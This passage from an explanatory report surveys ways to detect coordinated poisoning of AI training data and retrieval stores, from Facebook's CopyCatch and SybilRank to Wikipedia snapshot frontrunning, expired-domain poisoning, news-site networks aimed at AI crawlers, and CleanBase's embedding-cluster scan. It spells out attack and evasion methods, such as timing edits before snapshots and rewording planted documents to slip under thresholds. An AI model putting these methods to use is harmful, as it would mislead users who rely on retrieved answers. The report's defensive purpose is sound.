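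They define lockstep behaviour as a group of at least n users and at least m Pages in which every user has Liked every Page, and the group's Likes on any one Page all fall within a window of length 2Δt. A looser version requires each user to match on only a share ρ of the Pages, so a group still qualifies if its users leave out a few Likes. Each Page has its own window, so an attacker who promotes one Page in January and another in July still leaves a match on both.

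Finding every such group exactly would take far too long, so the program searches from many random starting points at once:

1. It picks one Like at random and takes its Page and time as a first guess.
2. It collects the users who Liked the chosen Pages within the current windows.
3. It moves each window to fit those users' Likes more closely.
4. It adds or swaps in other Pages that the same users Liked at around the same time.
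5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, which in practice is enough for the groups to settle.

The definition also limits what an attacker can do without forming a detectable group. Facebook keeps its settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give the example of n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 Pages as fast as possible. Without the detector, the accounts could add 100,000 Likes. With it, all 1,000 can Like the first four Pages, but only 19 can safely Like each of the other 96, for a total of 5,824. After that, each Page can gain fewer than 20 Likes a week. This limit applies to an attacker who fills one Page after another. Finding the best strategy is related to a graph theory problem that mathematicians had not solved in general, so a different strategy might gain more Likes.

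Facebook ran CopyCatch regularly, and tests covered up to 10.4 billion Likes. Staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups from February 2013 and found deceit behind all of them, though with a sample that small, the true share could be as low as 87 percent. Malicious browser extensions explained 13 of the groups, fake accounts explained five, and stolen passwords, other malware and trickery explained the other four. Most groups therefore probably consisted of real people's accounts, which would have passed an identity check.

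The investigation does not show what CopyCatch missed. To measure that, Beutel and colleagues planted 20 attacks in an artificial network. In one run, CopyCatch caught nearly all the attackers in large groups and flagged no innocent users, but it often missed groups that barely met the minimum size.

### SynchroTrap and repeated actions

CopyCatch relies on users being able to Like a Page only once. Writers in a knowledge base can add many documents on one topic, so SynchroTrap, a later system that allows repeated actions, is a closer match. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes how Facebook and Instagram used it.

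SynchroTrap reduces every action to a user, a time and an object. The object can be a target, such as the account that a user follows, or a resource, such as the IP address that the user connects from. Attackers have trouble varying either one, because customers who buy followers want them on a particular account by a particular date, and machines cost money.

Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The program then measures the similarity of two users as the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions:

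similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

If one user has 10 actions, another has 8, and 6 match, the similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. The program links users whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set of users as a possible campaign. Facebook's security team kept only sets of more than 200 accounts, because almost all the accounts in sets of that size turned out to be malicious.

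In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns involving over two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that were in fact malicious:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
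| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing detectors for three of these activities had missed between 76 and 98 percent of the accounts that SynchroTrap found. Many of those detectors looked for abrupt changes in activity, so they were poor at finding accounts that each did a little at a time. The company could not calculate recall because nobody knew the total number of malicious accounts.

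Cao and colleagues also prove that SynchroTrap limits the number of malicious accounts that can act on one object, even if the attacker owns an unlimited number. If the detection period contains w matching windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. For a week divided into days, that is 35 accounts. But the paper's example divides a week into hours, so w is 168 and the limit is roughly 2 × 10⁴⁹. With hourly windows, the theorem gives an operator no practical protection, and the evidence for SynchroTrap comes from the results in the table.

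### Co-action networks

CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for matching times and targets, but accounts run by the same people may resemble each other in other ways. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) generalised the idea to any trace of behaviour that accounts share. It identified groups of Twitter accounts that were probably coordinated by comparing their identities, images, sequences of hashtags, retweets or timing. Its five case studies included US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency price manipulation. The method needs no labelled examples of past campaigns, which operators of knowledge bases rarely have.

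To apply this procedure to a knowledge base, a program could first list the traces each writer leaves, such as topic order, posting hours or file template. It would then link two writers for each trace they share, giving rare traces more weight because thousands of unrelated writers use the same word processor but very few cover the same nine obscure topics in the same order. Finally, it would remove the weak links and pass any remaining groups to a human reviewer.

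*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) takes a similar approach, inferring links between accounts using criteria specific to each coordination strategy. A search for accounts that boost each other's posts would use different evidence from a search for accounts that push the same hashtag. The choice of criteria matters because a group that avoids one kind of trace may still leave another.

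*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, cites research on grassroots activism and protests as well as election interference and anti-vaccine campaigns, so a group that these methods find may be harmless.

### Applying these methods to a knowledge base

The results so far come from e-mail, shops and social networks, and their use on AI knowledge bases is an argument by analogy. (MemShield, a defence described later, does use bursts as one of its features.) The translation is easy to write down:

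| Method | Tested on | Equivalent in a knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg's model | E-mail, paper titles, presidential speeches | Arrivals on each topic |
| Review bursts | Amazon reviews | Writers who appear in the same bursts |
| CopyCatch | Likes on Facebook Pages | Writers who cover the same topics at the same times |
| SynchroTrap | Five activities on Facebook and Instagram | The same, or writers who upload from the same address or with the same key |
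| Co-action networks | Twitter campaigns | Writers who share rare habits |

The numerical thresholds are harder to apply to RAG systems. Someone who sells Likes needs thousands of them, so a rule that allows only 19 accounts to act together ruins the business. An attacker on a RAG system needs only about five documents per question. Five writers could each add one document on each of 100 topics, all within the same minute, without reaching n = 20. They would also fall below SynchroTrap's minimum of 200 accounts.

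An operator would therefore have to lower n to perhaps three and raise m to compensate. Three writers who cover the same five topics in one week are probably journalists, but it would be worth investigating if they covered the same 60 unrelated topics, each time within ten minutes of one another. The explanation may be harmless, since local newspapers that print the same news agency's stories do this too, but there would be few enough cases for a person to check.

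An attacker can respond by using each account only once. Five documents on each of 100 topics would then need 500 accounts instead of five, but no two writers would share more than one topic, so CopyCatch would find nothing. The other signals are useful here because 500 new accounts may still share a few internet addresses, and they could produce the sudden rise in first-time writers that Xie and colleagues looked for. An attacker can avoid those signals too, at further expense, or spread the documents over months.

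These tests also depend on the writer field. For web pages, the log may name only the crawler's account, so the operator would have to use the domain or, on a forum, the poster's name.

### Edits timed to beat a snapshot

The study most directly relevant to AI data is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It showed that an attacker can poison training corpora by exploiting the dates on which curators copy the web.

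Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But AI developers usually train on Wikipedia's official snapshots. At the time of the study, the English edition made one on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, at nearly the same speed every time. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach article i:

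predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of article i in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

The prediction was usually right to within about 30 minutes. An edit made shortly before the snapshot would stay in it permanently, even if a volunteer reverted the live page five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

Without making any edits, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5 percent of English articles, the figure that Zou and colleagues cite. They based the estimate on the errors in their predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly volunteers reverse changes. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent. Limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses would prevent poisoning on that scale, but an attacker with one target needs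 only a few articles.

Frontrunning would be hard to spot with an ordinary burst test. The snapshot takes nearly a day and reaches each article at a different time, so edits to 50 articles could be spread over many hours. If a program instead measured how long before its article's snapshot each edit was made, all 50 edits would fall within the last hour or so. This test is inferred from how the attack works, and its false-positive rate would depend on how many honest edits fall in that window.

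Carlini and colleagues propose two defences that change the timetable instead:

- Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism. With a random order over 24 hours, an edit made at an arbitrary moment would have roughly a 10 percent chance (2.5/24) of being live when the program reached the article.
- Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. About half of the reversals in the records happened within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth.

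Random order gives less protection if the attacker uses Sybil accounts to put the false text back each time someone removes it. A delay fails against edits that nobody notices, which are more likely on obscure articles and in languages with few volunteers. A day's wait would hardly matter for a training corpus that developers use for months, but it would be a serious problem for a retrieval store that answers questions about the news.

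Ordinary web crawls have no equivalent group of volunteers whose corrections a curator could wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many different websites, but note that an attacker would respond by poisoning more websites. A curator using this rule would therefore have to check whether the sites were independent.

### Expired domains

Some datasets list only the web addresses of images, often with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different content from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives something different from what the curator saw. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images, for $60 a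 year.

Poisoning a tiny share of a dataset can be enough to do damage. Researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model put the targeted image in the attacker's chosen category 60 percent of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image worked over 90 percent of the time.

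Carlini and colleagues also used metadata to check real AI datasets for signs that someone had already done this. A changed image alone is weak evidence, because about 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one image that differed from the original, usually for ordinary reasons such as resizing. They therefore looked for domains where the images had changed and the registration record also showed a new purchase since the dataset's release. In CC3M, a smaller dataset whose original images they had, only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Counting any change to a file added two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a time. They found no attack in either dataset, though in LAION-400M they checked only a sample of a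 few thousand domains.

The proposed defence is to publish a hash of every image so that developers can reject any that have changed. This blocks the attack completely, but a developer who enforced the check on CC3M would lose 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Of the dataset's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Checking the hash only where the domain has changed owner would keep most of the lost images, but would miss an attacker who breaks into a site without buying it.

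Some curators acted on the warning. Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes, and 0.09 to 0.24 percent of their data was already on expired domains.

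## Mapping links, citations and shared infrastructure

Carlini and colleagues checked for resold domains one domain at a time. A program can also compare domains, since someone who runs several sites may link them together, rent one server for all of them and reuse a page design. A cross-reference graph records these connections. Its nodes are documents or sites, and an edge joins two nodes that link to each other, cite each other or share infrastructure.

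### What counts as an edge

| Edge | Where a program finds it | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperlink | The page's code | Ordinary reading recommendations |
| Citation | Reference lists and named sources | Two reports on the same subject |
| Shared hosting | The server's network address or security certificate | A large hosting company |
| Shared registration | The domain registry | A newspaper chain buying names in bulk |
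| Shared template | Page structure, file names, visitor-tracking codes | A popular free design |
| Copied text | Long runs of identical words | A press release |

Rare shared features should get more weight. Millions of sites share a network address with other sites because they use the same hosting company, so a shared address may mean nothing. A visitor-tracking code that appears on only two sites suggests that one person reads the statistics for both. A simple weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of all sites with the feature. A feature found on one site in ten gets a weight of 3.3, and one found on one site in a million gets 19.9.

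The operator also has to decide whether a node is a page or a whole site. In the Dark Sourcery campaign, scammers posted on genuine university websites. If each node is a site, the scam pages are credited with all the university's incoming links. If each node is a page, the scam pages probably have no incoming links, but neither do many of the university's own pages.

Many private document stores have almost no edges of these kinds. A company's contracts, support tickets and scanned manuals contain few hyperlinks and all sit on the company's own server. The operator can still connect documents by uploader, ingestion batch or parent, or build a similarity graph from their embeddings. But the best-known graph methods need evidence that an independent person thought a document worth linking to, and none of these edges provides it.

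### How SybilRank works

Graph-based Sybil defences assume that fake accounts have few links to honest ones. An attacker can easily create a thousand fake accounts and link them to one another, but a friendship with an honest account needs its owner's consent. Researchers call a link between an honest account and a fake one an attack edge.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced SybilRank, which relies on this assumption. The method uses random walks that start at an honest account and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen friend. A short walk will probably stay among honest accounts because there are few attack edges to cross, but a very long one can end anywhere.

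SybilRank calculates where such walks are likely to end:

1. A program divides the network into communities, and staff check a few accounts in each. Those that pass become the trusted seeds.
2. The program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds.
3. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them.
4. The program stops after about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts.
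5. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.
6. Staff inspect accounts from the bottom of the ranking upwards.

Step 3 gives account v this much trust after i steps:

T_i(v) = Σ T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u)

The sum covers every friend u of v, and deg(u) is the number of friends u has. The division in step 5 matters because a long walk visits each account in proportion to its number of friends. Without the division, honest people with few friends would look suspicious, and fake accounts could improve their position by befriending each other.

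Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. Staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. Random samples suggested that almost all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, and about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. Further up the ranking, the share dropped to about 50 percent and then to 10 percent. By comparison, only about 5 percent of the accounts that users reported as abusive were fake.

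At those rates, staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fake accounts through SybilRank and 10,300 hours through user reports. These results show high precision at the bottom of the list, but readers can't calculate recall because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high.

### An example with eight pages

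The same calculation works on web pages. In a simple example, four trusted pages, A, B, C and D, all link to one another, and four fake pages, W, X, Y and Z, do the same. The only link between the two groups joins D to W. As in SybilRank, trust can flow both ways along every link.

Each trusted page starts with 25 units of trust, and the fake pages start with none. In the first step, D gives 25/4 = 6.25 units to each of its four neighbours, including W. The other trusted pages have no links to fake pages, so the fakes now hold 6.25 of the 100 units. Since log₂ 8 = 3, the program stops after three steps, when the fakes hold 15.5 units.

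Now add two more links, from C to X and from B to Y. After three steps the fakes hold 37.1 units. Dividing each page's trust by its number of links gives these scores:

| Page | One link between the groups | Three links |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.82 | 4.56 |
| B and C | 6.82 | 4.10 |
| D | 5.77 | 4.10 |
| W | 1.92 | 2.57 |
| X and Y | 0.87 | 2.57 |
| Z | 0.87 | 2.08 |

The ranking is correct both times, but the lowest trusted page scores three times as much as the highest fake page with one link, and 1.6 times as much with three. If the program never stopped, every page would approach the same score (3.85 with one link, 3.33 with three), and the ranking would be useless.

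The example also shows why the direction of a link matters. A friendship needs both people's agreement, but anyone can link to Wikipedia without asking. If an operator lets trust flow both ways along every hyperlink, an attacker can create the two extra edges by adding two links to the fake pages. The operator should count a link only if it comes from a trusted page or the two pages link to each other. Even then, an attacker may be able to get a link from a trusted site by posting in its comment section.

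### TrustRank and links on the web

Web spam researchers had already dealt with one-way links. Spammers built link farms, large groups of pages that link to one another, because search engines treated links as recommendations. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen assumed that good pages seldom link to spam. They had an expert choose reputable pages as seeds, then passed trust from each page to the pages it linked to. With fewer than 200 seed sites, they could filter out spam from a significant part of the web indexed by the search engine AltaVista.

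Unlike SybilRank, TrustRank also gives the walk a fixed chance of jumping back to a seed at each step and continues the calculation until the scores settle. With a 15 percent chance of jumping back and one-way flow from D to W, the four fake pages in the example end up with 27 of the 100 units. They keep so much because they never link back to the trusted group, so trust leaves them only through the jumps.

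Cao and colleagues compared SybilRank with EigenTrust, which uses the same basic mechanism as TrustRank. In most of their simulated attacks, EigenTrust's false-positive and false-negative rates were at least 20 percent higher than SybilRank's. EigenTrust gave accounts near the seeds a lot of trust and the rest very little. In one simulation with five seeds, more than 9,400 of 10,000 honest accounts scored in the same low range as the fakes. Adding links among the fakes raised some of them in EigenTrust's ranking but made them easier to detect with SybilRank.

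### What few documents and new documents do to the ranking

If an attacker places g attack edges at random in a well-connected network of n accounts, the number of fakes that SybilRank ranks above honest accounts is provably at most proportional to g log n. For a million accounts, log₂ n is about 20, so one attack edge might let through about 20 fakes, which is enough for an attacker who needs five documents. The exact number depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

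The ranking also gets worse as attack edges increase. Cao and colleagues simulated 5,000 fake accounts attached to 10,000 real Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, a randomly chosen honest account ranked above a randomly chosen fake 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Fakes ranked even higher when they befriended people close to the seeds, so an operator should keep the list of seeds secret.

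New documents are harder to judge. An honest page published this morning has had no time to attract links, so SybilRank would put it at the bottom with the planted ones. At Tuenti, the researchers left out very recent accounts. A retrieval store used to answer questions about the news can't leave out new documents, and planted documents are often new.

*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook method that needs less history. It examines whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. It performed well on accounts that had sent only a few requests. A web crawler could similarly record which established sites a new site links to and whether any link back. However, a missing link back is weaker evidence than a declined request, because most site owners never notice who links to them.

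### Sybils that do not link to each other

Fakes may also lack links to one another. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied about 660,000 Sybil (fake) accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011). About 70 percent of the fakes were not friends with any other fake. Most links between fakes seem to have been accidental, and the accounts mixed with ordinary users instead of forming close communities.

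This rules out any method that only looks for a tight cluster of fakes. SybilRank doesn't need a cluster, because it relies on there being few links between fake and honest accounts. A fake with no friends receives no trust and ranks last. The more serious problem for SybilRank is that the fakes on Renren had befriended real users, and each of those friendships is an attack edge.

Tuenti's fake accounts did form dense groups. Cao and colleagues point out that people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every fake account started with at least one friend, the account that invited it. The open web is closer to Renren in this respect, because a new site needs no invitation. Attackers also have less reason to link planted documents together now, because the basic RAG design ignores the links that search engines counted.

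Later methods tried to account for fake accounts that had befriended real users. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which honest users are likely to accept a stranger's request and reduces the weight of their friendships, so that less trust passes to fake accounts. On the social network Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank. A knowledge base could similarly give less weight to links from forums, open wikis and comment sections, where strangers can add links.

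### How FRAUDAR finds dense blocks

Documents that never link to each other may still link to the same obscure pages. To find such groups, a program can put the documents or sites on one side of a graph and the pages they link to on the other. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) built FRAUDAR to search this kind of graph, where fraudsters also add links to popular targets to make their accounts look normal. The density of a block is the total weight of its edges divided by its number of nodes. A link to a target with d incoming links has the weight:

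w = 1 / ln(d + 5)

For example, suppose five sites all link to the same four obscure pages, which no other site links to. These sites and pages form a block with 20 edges and 9 nodes. Each edge has a weight of 1/ln 10, or 0.434, so the density is 20 × 0.434 / 9 = 0.97. The five sites then add links to a Wikipedia page that a million other sites link to, and each new edge has a weight of only 0.072. Including the Wikipedia page would lower the density to 0.90, so the densest block excludes it and the attackers gain nothing. If all edges had equal weight, including the page would raise the density from 2.2 to 2.5, and the program would start adding honest sites that also link to Wikipedia.

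FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node that contributes the least weight. It records the density at each stage and returns the densest block it found. This shortcut always finds a block at least half as dense as the densest in the graph, so if it returns a block with density 3, no block in the graph has a density above 6.

This limits how much fraud can go undetected. If 50 sites all link to the same obscure pages, they can share at most 46 before their density passes 6. But five sites can't exceed a density of 2.2, however many pages they share, so the limit doesn't constrain them. The limit also loosens as the densest honest block gets denser, and the newspapers that subscribe to one press agency could form a very dense one.

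FRAUDAR found a block of more than 4,000 accounts in a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follower links. Most of these accounts had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

### The VisionHeight network

In October 2026 the digital security company VisionHeight identified a network of 37 sites that pose as local news outlets and promote candidates, mostly Democrats, in US elections. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported that the network covered 14 states and targeted AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

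*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR investigation, describes one such site, the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site's source code labels its pages as news articles, but all 16 of its stories are about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in Michigan. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him first and cited the site.

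Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question once. When it repeated one of them five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. The operators had made the sites easy for AI systems to use, with many articles in question-and-answer form and a plain-text file listing each site's articles. They also explicitly gave a long list of AI crawlers permission to visit.

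The best evidence of a common operator was infrastructure. Using registry and security certificate data, VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt, an investigator at another company, found that all the sites went up on September 15 and that all but one of the domains were registered within eight minutes. This shared timing connects every pair of those 36 domains, giving a graph with 630 edges even if no site links to any other.

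Close registration times are stronger evidence when a program compares two particular sites than when it searches all new domains. If two unrelated people each register a site at a random moment in the same year, the chance that they do so within eight minutes of each other is about one in 33,000. But if people register 100,000 domains a day worldwide, about 560 of them fall in any given eight minutes, and most are unrelated to this network. A program should therefore combine registration time with other evidence, such as a shared template or a common focus on American local politics. The operator could also have avoided such closely matching times by buying the domains over several months.

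A ranking based on trusted links might have helped, but the test doesn't show whether it did. Google said its AI features rely on its search ranking systems, which would fit Gemini's results. But in early October at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site. Google then found that the site violated a policy and acted against it, so the later results may partly reflect that action.

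Shared infrastructure also didn't reveal who the operators were. NPR could not find them, and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement. Honest publishers register several domains at once too, so an analyst would still have to check whether the sites disclose a common owner. These sites didn't, and the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told NPR that the operators should have disclosed their funding or at least said the sites were linked.

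### The Pravda network

In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed a network of at least 193 pro-Russian sites in its report *Portal Kombat*. Most were older news portals named after places in Russia and Ukraine. Only five had "pravda" in their addresses, though many more such addresses appeared later. The sites published almost nothing original and mostly copied material from Russian news agencies, pro-Russian social media accounts and official websites.

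The investigators connected the sites largely through shared technical features. Several sites for readers in different European countries used the same server address in Russia, the same page structure and the same external links. These features still help identify the network when it publishes in a new language or on a new subject, because the operators can translate an article without changing the server. But the operators could have avoided sharing an address by renting separate servers.

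Lawfare describes a network of about 150 sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week to dominate search results and influence AI models. Some researchers call this "LLM grooming". How well it works is in dispute.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten major chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33 percent of the time. The tests included leading questions and requests from someone posing as a propagandist, as well as neutral questions, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see the claims.

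Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates in four chatbots. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They concluded that the main cause was data voids, subjects with few reliable pages, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. Their questions differed from NewsGuard's, which could explain much of the gap between 5 and 33 percent.

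The latest comparable test, from July 2026, covers false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, so it doesn't measure Pravda alone. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 claims. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the claim was true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims.

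Some evidence in the same report supports the data void explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are rare. But the propaganda sites may still do harm. State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a claim than in answers where it succeeded.

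A new story can create a data void for a few days. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

The two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can fill a void before reliable sources do. None of these tests measured Pravda's own effect, which would require asking each question twice, once with the network's pages available to the chatbot and once with them removed.

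## Finding suspicious clusters in embedding space

The documents in a campaign may share no links, servers or writers, but they still have to support the same false claim. Embeddings can measure this resemblance, so a program can look for unusually tight clusters, either in the whole knowledge base or among the passages retrieved for one question.

### Why planted passages lie close together

Planted passages must match the question, which limits how far apart they can be. If two passages each have a cosine similarity of c with the question, their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when c = 0.9 but only 0.28 when c = 0.8, and it also applies to legitimate passages that match the question. Planted passages are closer together than the limit requires because they also name the same false answer, and often because one model wrote them all from one prompt.

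In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how closely planted passages cluster under three attacks, each on three sets of 100 questions. In 896 of the 900 cases, the planted passages were closer on average to one another than to the honest passages retrieved with them. One set came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that researchers usually pair with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For the basic *PoisonedRAG* attack on that set, the average distance between planted passages corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.93, compared with 0.77 between honest ones.

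The 0.93 is partly due to the five passages sharing an opening sentence. When the attacker instead tunes each opening separately to the retriever, the figure drops to about 0.86, still well above 0.77.

Standard anomaly detection looks for items that lie far from everything else, so here it would mostly find honest passages. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tried two such filters. Removing the passages least relevant to the question eliminated all the planted passages in only 8 percent of attacks, and removing the passages most isolated from the rest did so in only 17 percent. A filter that looked for a dense group did so in 73 percent.

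### How CleanBase scans a whole store

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, describe a program that searches the entire store for dense groups before anyone asks a question:

1. It embeds every document and links each one to its k most similar documents, with k = 10 by default. The result is a nearest-neighbour graph, in which every link has a weight equal to the cosine similarity of the two documents.
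2. It takes a random half of the links and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their weights. It then keeps only the links whose weight exceeds a threshold τ = μ + zσ, with z = 2.5 by default.
3. It looks for cliques, groups of three or more documents in which every pair still has a link, and flags every document in them.

Suppose the mean similarity is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With z = 2.5, the threshold is 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. Three planted documents with pairwise similarities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.87 are all linked to each other, so the program flags them. If the attacker rewords one document until the 0.87 falls to 0.83, that link disappears. The other two links remain, but the three documents no longer form a clique, so the program misses any of them that don't belong to another clique.

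Larger groups are harder to hide. Five documents form ten pairs, and at most six of those pairs can be linked without three documents all being linked to each other. The attacker must therefore push at least four pairs below the threshold, and probably more in practice, because two documents that both closely resemble a third usually resemble each other.

The first two steps are both essential. When Jin and colleagues skipped the threshold, the program flagged 99.5 percent of the honest documents in the Natural Questions store, because nearly every document forms a clique with some of its neighbours. When they instead skipped the neighbour search and linked every pair above a threshold based on randomly chosen documents, the graph for the same store had 2.34 billion links, too many to search for cliques in a reasonable time.

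Jin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on both error rates, but these have little practical use. The bound on the false-positive rate includes the number of ways to choose k documents from N, multiplied by pᵏ, where N is the number of other documents in the store and p is the probability that two documents from outside the same campaign exceed the threshold. For 2.7 million documents and k = 10, this term alone exceeds 100 percent unless p is below about two in a million. The bound on missed documents depends on how similar the planted documents are to one another, which the attacker controls.

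### What CleanBase catches and misses

Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks on six stores holding between 5,183 and 5.4 million documents. The false-positive rate averaged just under 2 percent, so in a store of millions, tens of thousands of harmless documents would be flagged. The rate was highest, at 4 percent, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

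The share of planted documents that CleanBase missed varied much more. In the table, the "instruction" attacks are five variants in which the document tells the model outright to give the false answer. GASLITEing tunes passages to match many questions at once, and Phantom writes passages that several different questions can trigger. The figures are averages over the six stores:

| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success without CleanBase | Attack success with CleanBase |
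|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction attacks | 0–2.0% | 75.2–84.8% | 5.2–8.2% |
| GASLITEing | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, retriever unknown | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 40.2% | 11.5% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, retriever known | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |

An attack success rate of 5 or 6 percent is probably close to the lowest possible in this test. For the simplest instruction attack, no planted document reached the top five after cleaning, yet 6.3 percent of the answers still matched the attacker's, presumably because the models made those mistakes on their own.

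CleanBase did worst against the version of *PoisonedRAG* that tunes each opening separately. In the Natural Questions store, it missed 72.6 percent of those documents, and attack success fell only from 91 to 73 percent. But detectors that read one document at a time did worse on this attack. DataSentinel missed 97.2 percent of the planted documents on average. PromptGuard missed 44.8 percent and wrongly flagged 27.9 percent of the harmless ones.

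CleanBase's detection rate also depends heavily on the encoder. It missed 9.6 percent of the basic *PoisonedRAG* documents in the Natural Questions store with its default encoder, but 92.6 percent with ANCE, another widely used encoder. An operator should therefore plant test documents and check how many the scan finds before relying on it.

Deleting the flagged documents had little effect on retrieval for ordinary questions. On average, the retriever found 53.6 percent of the documents that supported the right answer, compared with 53.9 percent before the deletion. Jin and colleagues attribute the small drop to redundancy, since several documents often contain the same fact.

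They also wrote questions about harmless documents that at least one of three detectors had flagged. For these questions, the share of source documents found fell from 93.8 to 85.0 percent. This test probably understates the damage, because CleanBase had likely kept most of the sampled documents. In the Natural Questions store, for instance, PromptGuard flagged 36 percent of the harmless documents, while CleanBase flagged only 1.8 percent. If CleanBase deletes the only document that answers a question, the system can no longer retrieve the answer.

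### Attackers who know about CleanBase

Jin and colleagues tested two ways of making planted documents less alike. In the first, the attacker knew how CleanBase works but not its settings, and had GPT-4o-mini reword the documents to differ from each other as much as possible. CleanBase then missed 20.3 percent of them on average. Even so, it reduced the attack's success rate from 46.8 percent of questions without any defence to 20 percent.

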